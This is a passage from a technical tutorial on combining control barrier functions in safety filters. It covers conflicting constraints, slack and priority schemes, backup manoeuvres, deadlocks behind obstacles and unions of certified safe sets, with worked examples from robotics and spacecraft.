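If a test finds a state where no allowed input satisfies every barrier condition, the designer can redesign the barriers, adjust the filter while it runs, or give up part of the guarantee. Redesigning the barriers keeps the guarantee but usually shrinks the joint safe set. Adjusting the filter while it runs keeps the guarantee only under conditions that are harder to check. Slack, priorities and fallback actions still give the controller an input during a conflict, but at least one constraint may lose its guarantee.

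### Designing each barrier for a smaller input set

Breeden and Panagou's method lets the designer build each barrier separately, provided that each one leaves part of the input unused. The designer pretends that the system accepts only inputs from a reduced set $U'$ inside $U$. Each barrier must then have an input in $U'$ that points along its own row $L_g b_k$ and satisfies its condition.

The barriers must also be non-interfering, which means that for every pair and at every state

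$$L_g b_i(x) \cdot L_g b_j(x) \ge 0.$$

The rows are then at most 90 degrees apart, so an input that raises one barrier along its row never lowers another.

To see why this works for two barriers, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the inputs that satisfy the separate conditions, where $w_1$ is the longer one. The sum of $w_1$ and the part of $w_2$ perpendicular to $w_1$ satisfies both conditions. The perpendicular part has no effect on the first barrier. For the second barrier, the sum does at least as well as $w_2$, because it replaces the part of $w_2$ along $w_1$ with all of $w_1$, which is at least as long. $U'$ only has to be small enough that such sums stay in $U$.

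If each of two input components lies between $-1$ and $1$, the diamond $|u_1| + |u_2| \le 1$ is a small enough choice of $U'$, provided the longer input comes first. Starting instead from the shorter input $(0.71, 0.29)$ and adding the part of $(0, 1)$ perpendicular to it gives about $(0.35, 1.15)$, which is outside the limits. If the limit is on the length of an input with $m$ components, $U'$ can contain all inputs up to $1/\sqrt{m}$ of that length. $U'$ must be smaller if a barrier needs an input in a direction other than that of its own row, for example a diamond of size 0.83 instead of 1.

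If a constraint $s$ depends only on position and its barrier has the form $b = s' + \varphi(s)$, the barrier's row does not depend on the choice of $\varphi$. The designer can therefore check for interference before building any barriers.

In the earlier example of a point mass heading into a corner, the constraints are $s_1 = -q_1 - q_2$ and $s_2 = -q_1 + q_2$. Their rows $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ are perpendicular, so the barriers do not interfere. The original barriers assumed that the mass could brake at 2 along each wall's normal coordinate $s_i$. Within the diamond it can brake at only 1, which gives

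$$b_i = \sqrt{2 s_i} + s_i'.$$

The stopping distance from speed 1 doubles from $1/4$ to $1/2$. The state that caused the conflict, at speed 1 and a distance of $1/4$, now has $b_i \approx -0.29$ and lies outside both safe sets. At a distance of $1/2$, both barriers are zero and each condition requires $s_i'' \ge 1$. The input $(-1, 0)$ satisfies both.

The same input works throughout the new joint safe set, except on the walls themselves, where the square root has no derivative. It makes $s_i'' = 1$, so

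$$b_i' = 1 + \frac{s_i'}{\sqrt{2 s_i}} = \frac{b_i}{\sqrt{2 s_i}} \ge 0.$$

The repair also slows the mass far from the corner. It lowers the highest permitted approach speed from $2\sqrt{s_i}$ to $\sqrt{2 s_i}$, or 29%, even where only one wall is near and the mass could safely brake harder.

### Removing the states that still conflict

If the walls meet at a sharper angle, with $s_1 = -q_1 - 1.25 q_2$ and $s_2 = -q_1 + 1.25 q_2$, the product of their rows is $1 - 1.5625 = -0.5625$ and the barriers interfere. Breeden and Panagou then remove the conflicting states step by step:

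1. Build each barrier for the reduced input set.
2. Search the states where at least two barriers are zero, and keep those where no allowed input stops all of these barriers from falling.
3. Group the conflicting states into clusters, and add a barrier whose safe set excludes one cluster. Build it for the reduced input set too, so that it causes fewer new conflicts.
4. Repeat until no conflicting states remain or the joint safe set is empty.

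States with only one barrier at zero need no search, because that barrier has a suitable input by design. If the algorithm ends with a non-empty set and the search has missed nothing, some allowed input signal can keep the system in the set for all time.

The algorithm was tested on a rotating body with an instrument that must not point in either of two directions. Two barriers described the forbidden cones and six limited the rotation speed. The search found two clusters of conflicting states, and the algorithm removed them by adding two more cones. This took 1,052 seconds, while sampling ten times more coarsely took 0.30 seconds. Coarse sampling is only reliable if the barrier conditions hold with a larger margin between samples.

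A smaller example in the same paper shows that a search can easily miss a conflict. For the sharper corner, Breeden and Panagou add a third constraint, $s_3 = -q_1$, which limits the speed towards the corner, and state that the result is viable. The new barrier removes the conflict on the centre line but leaves others. At about $q = (-0.5, 0.36)$ and $v = (0.862, -0.432)$, the first two barriers are zero and the third is positive. The first two conditions together require $u_1 \le -1.036$, which is below the limit of $-1$. Lowering the assumed braking on both walls from 1.036 to 1 is a simpler repair that works here, because $(-1, 0)$ then satisfies both conditions, as in the first corner.

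### Barriers that are compatible by construction

Cohen and colleagues avoid the search when the constraints are upper and lower limits on several outputs. As in their compatibility proof above, this requires unbounded inputs, one output per input, and independent rows for different outputs.

Suppose the input first appears in an output's second derivative, as with the height of a drone. With the decay parameters from their simulations, the two limits on an output $y$ become

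$$-2y' - (y - y_{\min}) \ \le\ y'' \ \le\ -2y' + (y_{\max} - y).$$

The controller can choose each output's second derivative separately. The interval for $y''$ has length $y_{\max} - y_{\min}$ if both limits on the output use the same decay parameters. Otherwise the terms in $y'$ do not cancel when the conditions are added, and the interval can vanish at high speed.

The construction also makes a numerical solver unnecessary. If the filter measures the size of a correction by its effect on $y''$ rather than on the input, it only has to clip each desired $y''$ to its interval.

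In the earlier drone example, height and tilt use both outputs, leaving none for horizontal position. In a second simulation, Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction in the plane. They filter that acceleration and convert it into thrust and a tilt angle for the drone to follow. The drone stayed inside its rectangle even near the corners, where two limits were active at once. The guarantee now also depends on how closely the drone follows the commands.

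### A decay rate chosen at every step

If a conflict occurs where every barrier is still positive, a larger decay rate may resolve it. The filter can choose the rate together with the input. Breeden and Panagou give each barrier its own factor $\omega_k$ and a price $J_k > 0$ for raising it:

$$\min_{u \in U,\ \omega_k \ge 1}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k\,\omega_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f b_k(x) + L_g b_k(x)\,u \ge -\omega_k\,\alpha\,b_k(x).$$

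Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the single-barrier version in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* and showed that it has a solution wherever $b > 0$. The same reasoning holds for $K$ barriers, because any allowed input satisfies condition $k$ if $b_k$ is positive and $\omega_k$ is large enough.

At $b_k = 0$, however, the factor has no effect and the condition becomes $b_k' \ge 0$. *Feasibility-guaranteed safety-critical control with high-order control barrier function method* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to relaxing the decay rate. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows when the method still works for one barrier with unlimited inputs. The barrier has to be increasing without help from the input wherever $b$ and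 $L_g b$ are both zero. The filter then has a solution throughout the safe set, and its input is locally Lipschitz continuous. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the requirement as having a strictly inward input at each boundary point.

When several barriers are at zero, a single allowed input must keep all of them from falling. Variable decay rates therefore delay the solver's failure but don't resolve the two-wall conflict. With the mass on the centre line, 0.25 from the corner, and the original barriers with $\alpha = 1$, even the best input, $(-1, 0)$, requires a factor of 8 at speed 0.9, 98 at speed 0.99 and 998 at speed 0.999. At speed 1 no factor is enough. The mass cannot stop in time at any of these speeds, so a rapidly growing $\omega_k$ is a warning that the system may already be outside the viable region.

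The comparison argument also weakens. It now gives

$$b_k(t) \ge b_k(0)\,\exp\left(-\alpha \int_0^t \omega_k(\tau)\,d\tau\right),$$

which stays positive only while the integral is finite. A digital controller needs a limit on $\omega_k$ as well. If it holds its input for a time $\Delta t$, a positive barrier value can fall to about $(1 - \omega_k \alpha \Delta t)\,b_k$ in one step, so $\omega_k$ should stay well below $1/(\alpha \Delta t)$. With this cap, the program can again fail to have a solution inside the joint safe set.

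### Adapting the weights of a merged barrier

A merged barrier has only one condition, but the individual gradients can cancel and leave the input with no influence on it. Black and Panagou (2022), in *Adaptation for Validation of a Consolidated Control Barrier Function based Control Synthesis*, try to prevent this by giving every barrier its own smoothing parameter $\kappa_k$, which changes during operation:

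$$H = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa_k b_k}, \qquad L_g H = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,L_g b_k, \qquad p_k = \kappa_k e^{-\kappa_k b_k}.$$

If all the $\kappa_k$ are equal, $H \ge 0$ describes the same set as the smooth minimum. They prefer this to variable decay rates, whose performance depends heavily on the penalties the designer sets.

At each step, the controller finds the combinations of weights for which the rows $L_g b_k$ cancel. It splits the vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ into a part in those directions and a part perpendicular to them. A QP then chooses how fast each $\kappa_k$ changes, staying as close as possible to preset rates. Its constraints keep every $\kappa_k$ above a minimum and the perpendicular part of $p$ above a minimum length. If the perpendicular part is nonzero, $L_g H$ is also nonzero, so a large enough input can satisfy the merged condition. That condition must also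 include the effect of the changing $\kappa_k$ on $H$.

The theorem assumes unlimited inputs, at least one nonzero row $L_g b_k$, and a nonzero $L_g H$ at the start. It sets no upper limit on the $\kappa_k$, which is a problem in the corridor of width 1 with $x' = u$. There, $L_g H = p_1 - p_2$ should be positive near the left wall and negative near the right wall, but it cannot change sign without passing through zero.

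Suppose the robot starts in the left half with equal parameters and drives right. $L_g H$ is positive and must stay positive, so moving right always counts as an improvement and the filter never brakes. With $\kappa_1$ fixed at 3, $\kappa_2$ must exceed about 56 when the robot is 0.1 from the right wall and about 860 when it is 0.01 away. The required $\kappa_2$ grows without limit as the robot approaches the wall, so the guarantee that $L_g H$ stays nonzero for all time fails in this example. With two or more input components, the gradient can turn without passing through zero, so this problem need not arise.

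Black and Panagou tested the method in a simulated warehouse with several robots and on real ground rovers. They report that the rovers reached their goals safely among other vehicles that did not react to them, some driving aggressively and some conservatively.

### Keeping the set of common inputs from closing

The input set $U_{\text{all}}(x)$ usually shrinks before it becomes empty. Parwana, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Space Monitoring for Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, measure its volume $V_u(x)$ and try to keep it above zero with one more barrier condition:

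$$V_u' \ge -\alpha_V V_u.$$

If the designer can find a valid CBF whose safe set contains only states with $V_u \ge \epsilon$ for some $\epsilon > 0$, and the system starts in that set, the constraints can remain compatible for all time. Parwana and colleagues computed such a function for a simulated car with a fixed speed, one steering input and three obstacles. For larger systems, they use the volume $V_u$ itself without proving that it is a CBF.

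An input can satisfy the volume condition without lying in $U_{\text{all}}(x)$, since briefly violating an original barrier condition can sometimes enlarge the set. The filter therefore enforces the original conditions strictly and relaxes the volume condition with a penalised slack variable. This prioritises safety over future compatibility but removes the theoretical guarantee.

The steps at each state are:

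1. Collect the barrier conditions and input limits, which together describe a polytope of inputs.
2. Estimate its volume from the largest ball or ellipsoid that fits inside.
3. Differentiate the estimate with respect to the state.
4. Solve the QP with the original conditions and the relaxed volume condition.

Finding the ball requires only a linear program, but the ball can severely underestimate the volume, and several balls may be equally large. The ellipsoid is more accurate and takes longer to compute, though it was fast enough for real-time use with ten constraints. Random sampling gave the best volume estimates, but its gradients were too noisy for control.

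In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden zones and moving people. Each run ended after 7 seconds or when the QP had no solution. The table shows average run times in seconds. For the volume condition, it gives the range over three settings of $\alpha_V$.

| Scene | Plain filter | With volume condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1: small variations, moderate speed gain | 1.67 | 3.53–4.37 |
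| 2: small variations, high speed gain | 1.29 | 1.86–3.04 |
| 3: large variations | 1.64 | 3.65–4.74 |

The condition clearly helps, but some runs still ended without a solution. With a limit of 7 seconds, an average of 4.74 seconds means that at least 32% did, compared with at least 77% for the plain filter in the same scene.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler measure for a single barrier, the largest margin by which any allowed input can satisfy its condition:

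$$b_F(x) = L_f b(x) + \alpha\,b(x) + \max_{u \in U} L_g b(x)\,u.$$

One method treats $b_F$ as another barrier and uses a small quadratic program to choose its decay rate so that the two conditions are compatible. In simulations of a three-joint robot arm with torques limited to 5 newton-metres, the filter always had a solution with this constraint and sometimes had none without it.

The method does not address conflicts between barriers. It applies one barrier at a time, inside a zone around each obstacle, and assumes that these zones never overlap. Its general proof also has a gap. The nominal controller acts unfiltered outside the zones, so if the input is an acceleration, the robot can enter a zone too fast for the barrier's guarantee to apply.

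### Slack variables

When neither redesign nor adjustment is enough, the designer can let the filter violate a condition at a cost. Each barrier gets a slack variable $\sigma_k \ge 0$, and its condition becomes

$$L_f b_k(x) + L_g b_k(x)\,u \ge -\alpha\,b_k(x) - \sigma_k.$$

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds slack to the learned barrier conditions but not to the input limits. The program therefore has a solution as long as the input limits allow at least one input, and the input is still guaranteed to stay within its physical range, however large the slack becomes.

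A barrier that needs slack loses the guarantee that its safe set is forward invariant. If the slack never exceeds $\bar\sigma$ and the system starts in the safe set, a weaker bound remains:

$$b_k(t) \ge -\frac{\bar\sigma}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\bar\sigma = 0.2$, the barrier value cannot fall below $-0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is $-20$, which may give no protection.

The form of the penalty also affects how much slack the filter uses. A common choice is $\rho\sigma_k^2$, which is almost zero for very small violations, so the filter uses some slack whenever a constraint affects the input, even if it could satisfy the constraint completely. In the pillar example from the first section, the nominal input misses the required rate by 5 and the row has length 4. The quadratic penalty leaves a slack of $5/(1 + 16\rho)$, which is 0.29 for $\rho = 1$ and 0.003 for $\rho = 100$.

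A linear penalty $\rho\sigma_k$ gives zero slack if $\rho$ is large enough, which here means above 0.625. This threshold rises as the barrier's gradient shrinks, so a fixed $\rho$ may be too small for a learned barrier with flat spots.

### Priorities among constraints

Slack also requires deciding which constraint to relax. At the unrepaired corner state, each wall's condition requires $s_i'' \ge 2$. Full braking with $u_1 = -1$ leaves a total slack of at least 2, which the filter can divide in different ways.

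| Rule | Input | Slack on walls 1 and 2 | Result if the input stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, heavy quadratic penalties | about $(-1, 0)$ | 1 and 1 | The mass crosses both walls at the corner after 0.29 s |
| Wall 1 first | $(-1, -1)$ | 0 and 2 | The mass crosses wall 2 after 0.25 s but does not cross wall 1 |

Under equal linear penalties, these two inputs score almost the same because their total slack is equal. If wall 1 is the edge of a cliff and wall 2 is a soft barrier, the designer should therefore state the order of priority explicitly.

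Large penalty weights only approximate a priority order among constraints. To enforce the order exactly, the filter first finds the smallest total slack for the most important group of constraints. It then fixes those slacks and does the same for each remaining group in turn. Finally, it picks the input closest to the nominal one. The physical input limits apply at every stage. Solving the extra optimization problems adds computing time, and the input can jump when the conflict changes.

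A priority order preserves the top group's guarantee if that group's constraints are always compatible with each other and with the input limits, and if the controller is regular enough. The designer should test that group separately. Lower groups lose their guarantees whenever they need slack.

### A fallback when the solver finds no input

A filter without slack needs a fallback for when the solver finds no solution. Repeating the last input is risky, since that input may have caused the conflict. A zero input leaves a mass controlled by its acceleration moving at its current velocity. Full braking is often better, but at the unrepaired corner state even that comes too late.

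The controller can instead check a backup manoeuvre before it is needed. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that defines a safe set through a fixed backup policy and simulates that policy during operation. In a simple version, the controller predicts the next state under the filtered input, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state. It applies the input only if every barrier stays non-negative throughout the manoeuvre and the system ends in a safe state where it can remain. Otherwise it continues the manoeuvre that passed this check one step earlier.

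If the model is exact and an approved manoeuvre is available at the start, this method keeps all the constraints satisfied, even if the QP fails. When the mass approaches the corner along the centre line at speed 1, the check passes only while the corner is at least 0.5 away, so the controller starts braking in time. Zhang and colleagues note that the simulations greatly increase the computation and that a good backup policy is hard to design for a complex system.

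An unchecked fallback preserves none of the barrier guarantees, so the log should record when one is used. It should also record violated barrier conditions separately from unsafe states, because a barrier value can fall faster than its condition allows for several steps before it becomes negative, which marks an unsafe state.

| Remedy in use | Guarantee lost | What to record at each step |
|---|---|---|
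| Slack | Forward invariance for each barrier with $\sigma_k > 0$ | Every $b_k$ and $\sigma_k$, and the largest slack so far |
| Priorities | The same, for the groups that gave way | The order, the first group that needed slack, and the slacks |
| Unchecked fallback | Forward invariance for all barriers | The solver's status, the conflicting constraints, the fallback input, and the lowest $b_k$ until normal control resumes |
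| Checked fallback | None if the model is exact | The result of the check and the difference between predicted and actual states |

The solver should report a proven conflict separately from a timeout or a numerical error, because only a proven conflict is a reason to change the constraints. The earlier statistical test of compatibility also counts a run as a failure if its slack exceeds the solver's tolerance.

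### From symptom to remedy

The designer can work through these checks in order, starting with the recorded state where the filter failed.

1. **No state satisfies all the rules.** If the joint safe set is empty, none of these remedies can make the system safe. Change a threshold, retrain a barrier or drop a rule.
2. **The merged condition fails but the separate conditions have a common input.** Enforce the constraints separately or raise $\kappa$. Consider adaptive weights only if the inputs are practically unlimited and the $\kappa_k$ stay bounded in tests.
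3. **The separate conditions conflict, but one allowed input keeps every barrier that is at zero from falling.** Use variable decay rates with a cap based on the control step. If a factor keeps growing, treat the state as a boundary conflict and go to step 4.
4. **The barriers at zero conflict only because of the input limits.** Redesign them for a reduced input set. If their rows are more than 90 degrees apart, also add barriers that exclude the conflicting states.
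5. **The barriers at zero conflict even with unlimited inputs.** For upper and lower limits on the same output, use the construction by Cohen and colleagues with shared decay parameters. For other barriers, exclude the conflicting states.
6. **The system has too many state variables for a redesign.** Add a volume condition if the input has few components, and measure how much it reduces the failure rate on fresh runs.
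7. **Some conflicts remain.** Use a checked fallback if a reliable model and a backup manoeuvre exist. Otherwise rank the constraints, allow slack from the lowest group upwards, and log every use.

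## Measuring what the combination costs in performance

A combined controller can satisfy every safety constraint and still do its job badly. It may keep a robot out of safe parts of the room, override the nominal controller at almost every step, or stop the robot permanently in front of a pillar. Compatibility tests don't detect these failures. For example, under $x' = u$, a robot that stands still inside the joint safe set satisfies every barrier condition.

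### What to record

The share of safe states excluded is the fraction of a reference set that the controller's set leaves out. The best reference is the viability kernel $V$, which omits states from which a collision is inevitable, because excluding those states does not reduce performance. If $V$ is too hard to compute, the designer can sample the joint safe set instead, but this overstates the loss because that set includes those states.

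With a smooth minimum, this share can grow quickly with the number of barriers. Suppose a point with $x' = u$ must stay inside a box with sides of length 1, with one barrier per wall and $\kappa = 10$. Every state in the box is safe, and the point can stay there, but the merged set loses the regions where several walls are close at once.

| Dimensions | Barriers | Share of the box excluded |
|---|---|---|
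| 1 | 2 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 17.8% |
| 4 | 8 | 31.5% |

The designer should record the length of each correction, $\|u^* - u_{\text{nom}}\|$, and the share of steps at which it exceeds a small tolerance. The average length is not enough, because it can be the same for a filter that makes rare, large corrections and one that makes small corrections all the time.

Measuring task success requires a time limit. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020) compared several filters on 100 random layouts with five simulated robots. A run counted as converged once every robot was within 0.1 units of its destination and moving at less than 0.1 units per second. Every run that had not converged after 100 seconds had gridlocked, so timeouts should be counted separately from collisions.

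The designer should record both the share of steps at which the QP has no solution and the share of runs that contain such a step, as in the earlier statistical test of compatibility.

To measure how much each added constraint reduces performance, the designer can run the controller from the same starting states with no barriers, then with one, then two, and so on. The runs without barriers show how often the nominal controller fails on its own. A new barrier's effect depends on which ones are already there, so the designer should average the results over several random orders of adding them.

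Nakamura and colleagues tested one learned barrier on a robot arm, and Glotfelter and colleagues tested several hand-written barriers on wheeled robots. Neither study shows how collision and success rates change as a designer adds learned barriers.

### Safe but stuck behind one pillar

A pillar of radius 1 stands at the origin, with $b(x) = \|x\|^2 - 1$, $x' = u$ and $\alpha = 1$. The robot starts at $(-3, 0)$ and its goal is $(3, 0)$, directly behind the pillar. The nominal input is the vector from the robot to the goal.

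- At the start, $b = 8$ and the nominal input is $(6, 0)$, which would change $b$ at the rate $-36$. The limit is $-8$, so the filter cuts the speed to 1.33.
- On the way, the barrier condition holds with equality and $b$ shrinks as $8e^{-t}$.
- At $(-1, 0)$, $b = 0$ and the nominal input is $(4, 0)$. Any motion to the right would lower $b$, and the nominal input has no sideways part, so the filtered input is $(0, 0)$.

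The robot slows down as it approaches this point and stays there, even though the QP has a solution at every step and no barrier value becomes negative. A resting state away from the goal is called an undesired equilibrium, or deadlock.

How serious it is depends on what happens nearby. Let the robot touch the pillar at $(-\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, an angle $\theta$ away from the resting point. The filter removes the part of the nominal input that points into the pillar and keeps the part along the surface, which gives

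$$\theta' = 3 \sin\theta.$$

The angle grows, so the resting point is unstable and a small disturbance can free the robot. If the robot starts at $(-3, 0.01)$ instead of $(-3, 0)$, it draws level with the pillar's centre after about 3.4 seconds.

Now suppose the nominal controller also steers back to the straight line between start and goal, with the input $(3 - x_1, -c\,x_2)$. The previous case is $c = 1$. In general,

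$$\theta' = \left(3 + (1 - c)\cos\theta\right)\sin\theta,$$

which is negative for small positive $\theta$ when $c > 4$. With $c = 6$, a robot that touches the pillar within 53 degrees of the resting point slides back to it. A nominal controller that follows its path more strictly has therefore turned a harmless resting point into a trap.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, by Tan and Dimarogonas, cites a 2020 result that such stable deadlocks can occur with this system and a round obstacle. The result is for a related controller that treats progress towards the goal as a soft constraint.

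### Where several boundaries meet

*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* gives the general condition. When the constraints in a group $A$ affect the filter, its output is the nominal input plus a non-negative mix of the rows $L_g b_k$. The system rests where this mix cancels the nominal motion:

$$f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{nom}}(x) + \sum_{k \in A} \lambda_k\, g(x) g(x)^\top \nabla b_k(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

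At such a state, every $b_k$ in the group must be zero, because a constraint that affects the filter holds with equality, so $b_k' = -\alpha b_k$, and at rest $b_k' = 0$. If no constraint affects the filter, the system can rest only where it would rest under the nominal controller alone.

Two pillars of radius 1, centred at $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0, -0.8)$, show why combinations are worse than single constraints. The goal is at $(3, 0)$ and $c = 1$ again. The radii include the robot's own, so the pillars overlap where the gap is too narrow for the robot. Their boundaries cross at $(-0.6, 0)$, where the gradients are $(-1.2, -1.6)$ and $(-1.2, 1.6)$ and the nominal input is $(3.6, 0)$. With weights $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1.5$, the weighted gradients and the nominal input sum to zero, so the robot can come to rest there.

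With either pillar alone, the robot has a single resting point, which is unstable, and it gets past the pillar from almost every start. With both pillars present, a robot that touches the upper one anywhere between the notch and a height of about 1.06 slides down into the notch. A robot that touches the lower pillar likewise slides up into it. Small disturbances do not free the robot from the notch.

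This follows from a general result in *A Unified Stability Analysis*. Near a resting point, the filter pulls the state back towards each boundary involved at the rate $\alpha$. If there are as many boundaries as state variables, and their gradients are linearly independent, the pull covers every direction, so the resting point is always stable. This takes two boundaries in the plane, but would take 4,096 for a hidden state with 4,096 components.

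With fewer boundaries, stability depends on the remaining directions, those perpendicular to all the gradients involved. For $x' = u$, the matrix to examine is

$$J = \frac{\partial u_{\text{nom}}}{\partial x} + \sum_{k \in A} \lambda_k \nabla^2 b_k.$$

For the single pillar, the vertical direction gives $-c + 2 \cdot 2 = 4 - c$, which agrees with the threshold above. The first term measures how strongly the nominal controller pulls the robot back to its line, and the second measures how quickly the obstacle curves away. For a flat wall the second term is zero, so any sideways pull makes the resting point stable.

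The theorem in *A Unified Stability Analysis* says that a resting point is unstable if $v^\top J v > 0$ for some remaining direction $v$, and stable otherwise. Under $x' = u$ with one remaining direction, the sign does decide. With two or more, a positive value does not prove instability. Replace the pillar by a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions, with the goal at $(3, 0, 0)$ and the nominal input $(3 - x_1,\ -5x_2 + 10x_3,\ -5x_3)$. At $(-1, 0, 0)$, the part of $J$ in the two remaining directions is

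$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction $(0, 1, 1)$ gives $v^\top J v = 8$, but both eigenvalues of this smaller matrix are $-1$ and the robot stays stuck. For $x' = u$, the designer should therefore compute these eigenvalues.

The paper's simulation has three state variables and two overlapping ellipsoids as obstacles. The trajectory reaches the top of the curve where their surfaces meet and stays there.

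### Ways out of a deadlock and their limits

The resting condition contains the nominal controller, the dynamics and the barrier gradients, but not the decay rate $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ therefore cannot remove a deadlock on a boundary, though it can change the path the system takes to it. *A Unified Stability Analysis* describes an earlier method that uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict how long the system would stay deadlocked under different barrier settings, and adapts the settings to reduce that time.

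Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, change the pull towards the goal instead. Their controller uses a control Lyapunov function (CLF), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and which some input can always decrease. The controller reshapes the CLF during operation so that the goal remains the only stable resting point. In the pillar example, this would mean lowering $c$ from 6 to below 4.

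Their conditions cover quadratic barriers and CLFs, for systems that are either linear or have no drift and a full-rank input matrix. The unsafe regions must not overlap, which rules out the two pillars. Reis and Aguiar suggest replacing overlapping regions with one composite barrier, but whether this works depends on the barrier's shape. A smooth minimum with $\kappa = 10$ only moves the resting point in the notch back from $-0.60$ to $-0.66$, and the point remains stable. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the merged obstacle is round enough to make the point unstable, so the robot can get past. However, on the centre line it has to stay 1.32 away from the line between the pillars' centres, instead of 0.6.

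Using a CLF as a soft constraint can also create deadlocks far from any obstacle. The controller minimises $\frac12\|u\|^2 + \frac12 p\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the amount by which the CLF misses its required rate of decrease and $p$ is the penalty weight. For the system $x' = x + u$ with the CLF $W = x^2/2$ and the requirement $W' \le -W + \delta$, the system comes to rest at $x = \pm\sqrt{2/p}$, which is $\pm 1.41$ for $p = 1$ and $\pm 0.14$ for $p = 100$. The goal at zero is unstable for every $p$.

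Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program to remove all undesired resting points in the interior and one type on the boundary. The modified program also makes the goal locally stable and keeps the safe set forward invariant. Their analysis covers a single barrier, and Reis and Aguiar point out that other resting points on the boundary can remain.

Reis and Aguiar describe the limits of two other methods. One transforms the state space so that irregular obstacles become balls that move out of the way. It handles several obstacles, but the transformation may be hard to compute. The other perturbs the constraints in the QP to break the deadlock, but this can push the system out of the safe set if the deadlock is on a boundary.

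Often the most direct remedy is a nominal controller that plans a route around the obstacles, because the balance then never arises. A controller without a planner can at least detect a deadlock by checking whether the filtered speed stays near zero while the nominal speed does not. It can then head for a temporary goal to one side.

### How far the filter can push a system off course

Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of nominal performance when the task is to follow a reference trajectory. Let $e$ be the tracking error. They assume that the nominal controller is robust, in the sense that some function $W$ satisfies $W \ge p_1\|e\|^2$ and, under the nominal input,

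$$W' \le -p_2 W - p_3 \|\nabla W^\top g\|^2$$

for positive constants $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The filter adds a correction, whose length never exceeds some $M_c$. This adds at most $\|\nabla W^\top g\|\,M_c$ to $W'$. Completing the square gives $-p_3 z^2 + z M_c \le M_c^2/(4p_3)$ for any $z$, so

$$W' \le -p_2 W + \frac{M_c^2}{4 p_3}.$$

The comparison argument from the first section then gives

$$\|e(t)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{W(0)}{p_1}}\; e^{-p_2 t/2} + \frac{M_c}{2\sqrt{p_1 p_2 p_3}}.$$

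The initial error fades, leaving a term proportional to the largest correction, $M_c$. The number of constraints does not appear in the bound, so adding a barrier changes the bound only if it changes $M_c$.

The theorem covers upper and lower limits on outputs, with a bounded safe set and no input limits. But its inequality uses only the size of the correction, so the same calculation works for the robot stuck behind one pillar. With $c = 1$ and $W = \|e\|^2/2$, the best choice of constants makes the last term equal to $M_c$. The robot rests 4 units from its goal, where the filter's correction has length 4. If time is measured from when the robot is at rest, the bound approaches 4, which is exactly the error. The bound therefore limits how far the system ends up from its target but cannot rule out a deadlock. The designer can find $M_c$ only by running the system or by bounding the correction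 separately.

### Joining certified safe sets

Tight input limits often leave a designer with several small certified sets, for example one around each state where a known controller can hold the system. A filter for one set keeps the system inside that set. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) joins the sets with OR. This relaxes none of the rules, because each set already satisfies all of them. If the system can stay in each set forever, it can also stay in their union forever.

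The earlier rule for "at least $r$ of $p$" can enforce such a union, but its conditions may conflict. *SafeSpace* adds an auxiliary variable $\omega \ge 0$ that loosens them:

$$b_k' \ge -\alpha\, b_k - \omega\, \varphi(b_k - B), \qquad B = \max_k b_k.$$

The function $\varphi$ is zero at zero and positive elsewhere. The QP solves for $\omega$ together with the input, and its objective includes a penalty proportional to $\omega^2$.

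Suppose $b_1 = 0.4$, $b_2 = -0.3$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varphi(z) = z^2$. The system is in the first set only, so $B = 0.4$. With $\omega = 0$, the second barrier would have to rise by at least 0.3 per second, even though the system does not have to enter the second set. With $\omega = 2$, the second barrier may fall at up to 0.68 per second. The first barrier equals $B$, so $\omega$ does not relax its condition.

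A large enough $\omega$ can satisfy the condition of any set that does not contain the current state. The filter therefore needs only one allowed input that strictly satisfies the conditions of all the sets that do contain it. Ong and colleagues prove that, if such an input exists, the filtered input is continuous and the union of the sets is forward invariant. The system can pass from one set to another through their overlap without an explicit switch between controllers.

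They also enlarge each set before joining them, by adding the states from which a backup manoeuvre safely reaches it within a fixed time. Two simulations test the result:

- A satellite must keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction while following a path that repeatedly crosses this limit. With five joined sets, it stays safe and reaches the edge of the permitted region. With a single set it can't reach the edge.
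- A spacecraft orbits the asteroid Bennu with a maximum acceleration of 0.00025 metres per second squared. It must avoid a debris field and stay within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre. A single small set keeps it far from the desired orbit. Joining four sets lets it come closer, and joining four enlarged sets lets it follow the orbit for a large part of the mission.

The spacecraft stayed safe in all the variants. Ong and colleagues show the enlargement through trajectories but don't give it as a volume or percentage. They check each backup manoeuvre only at sampled times and assume it breaks no rule between those times. Each sampled time adds one inequality per set, so four sets with 100 samples each produce more than 400 inequalities.

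### Learning the decay rate together with the controller

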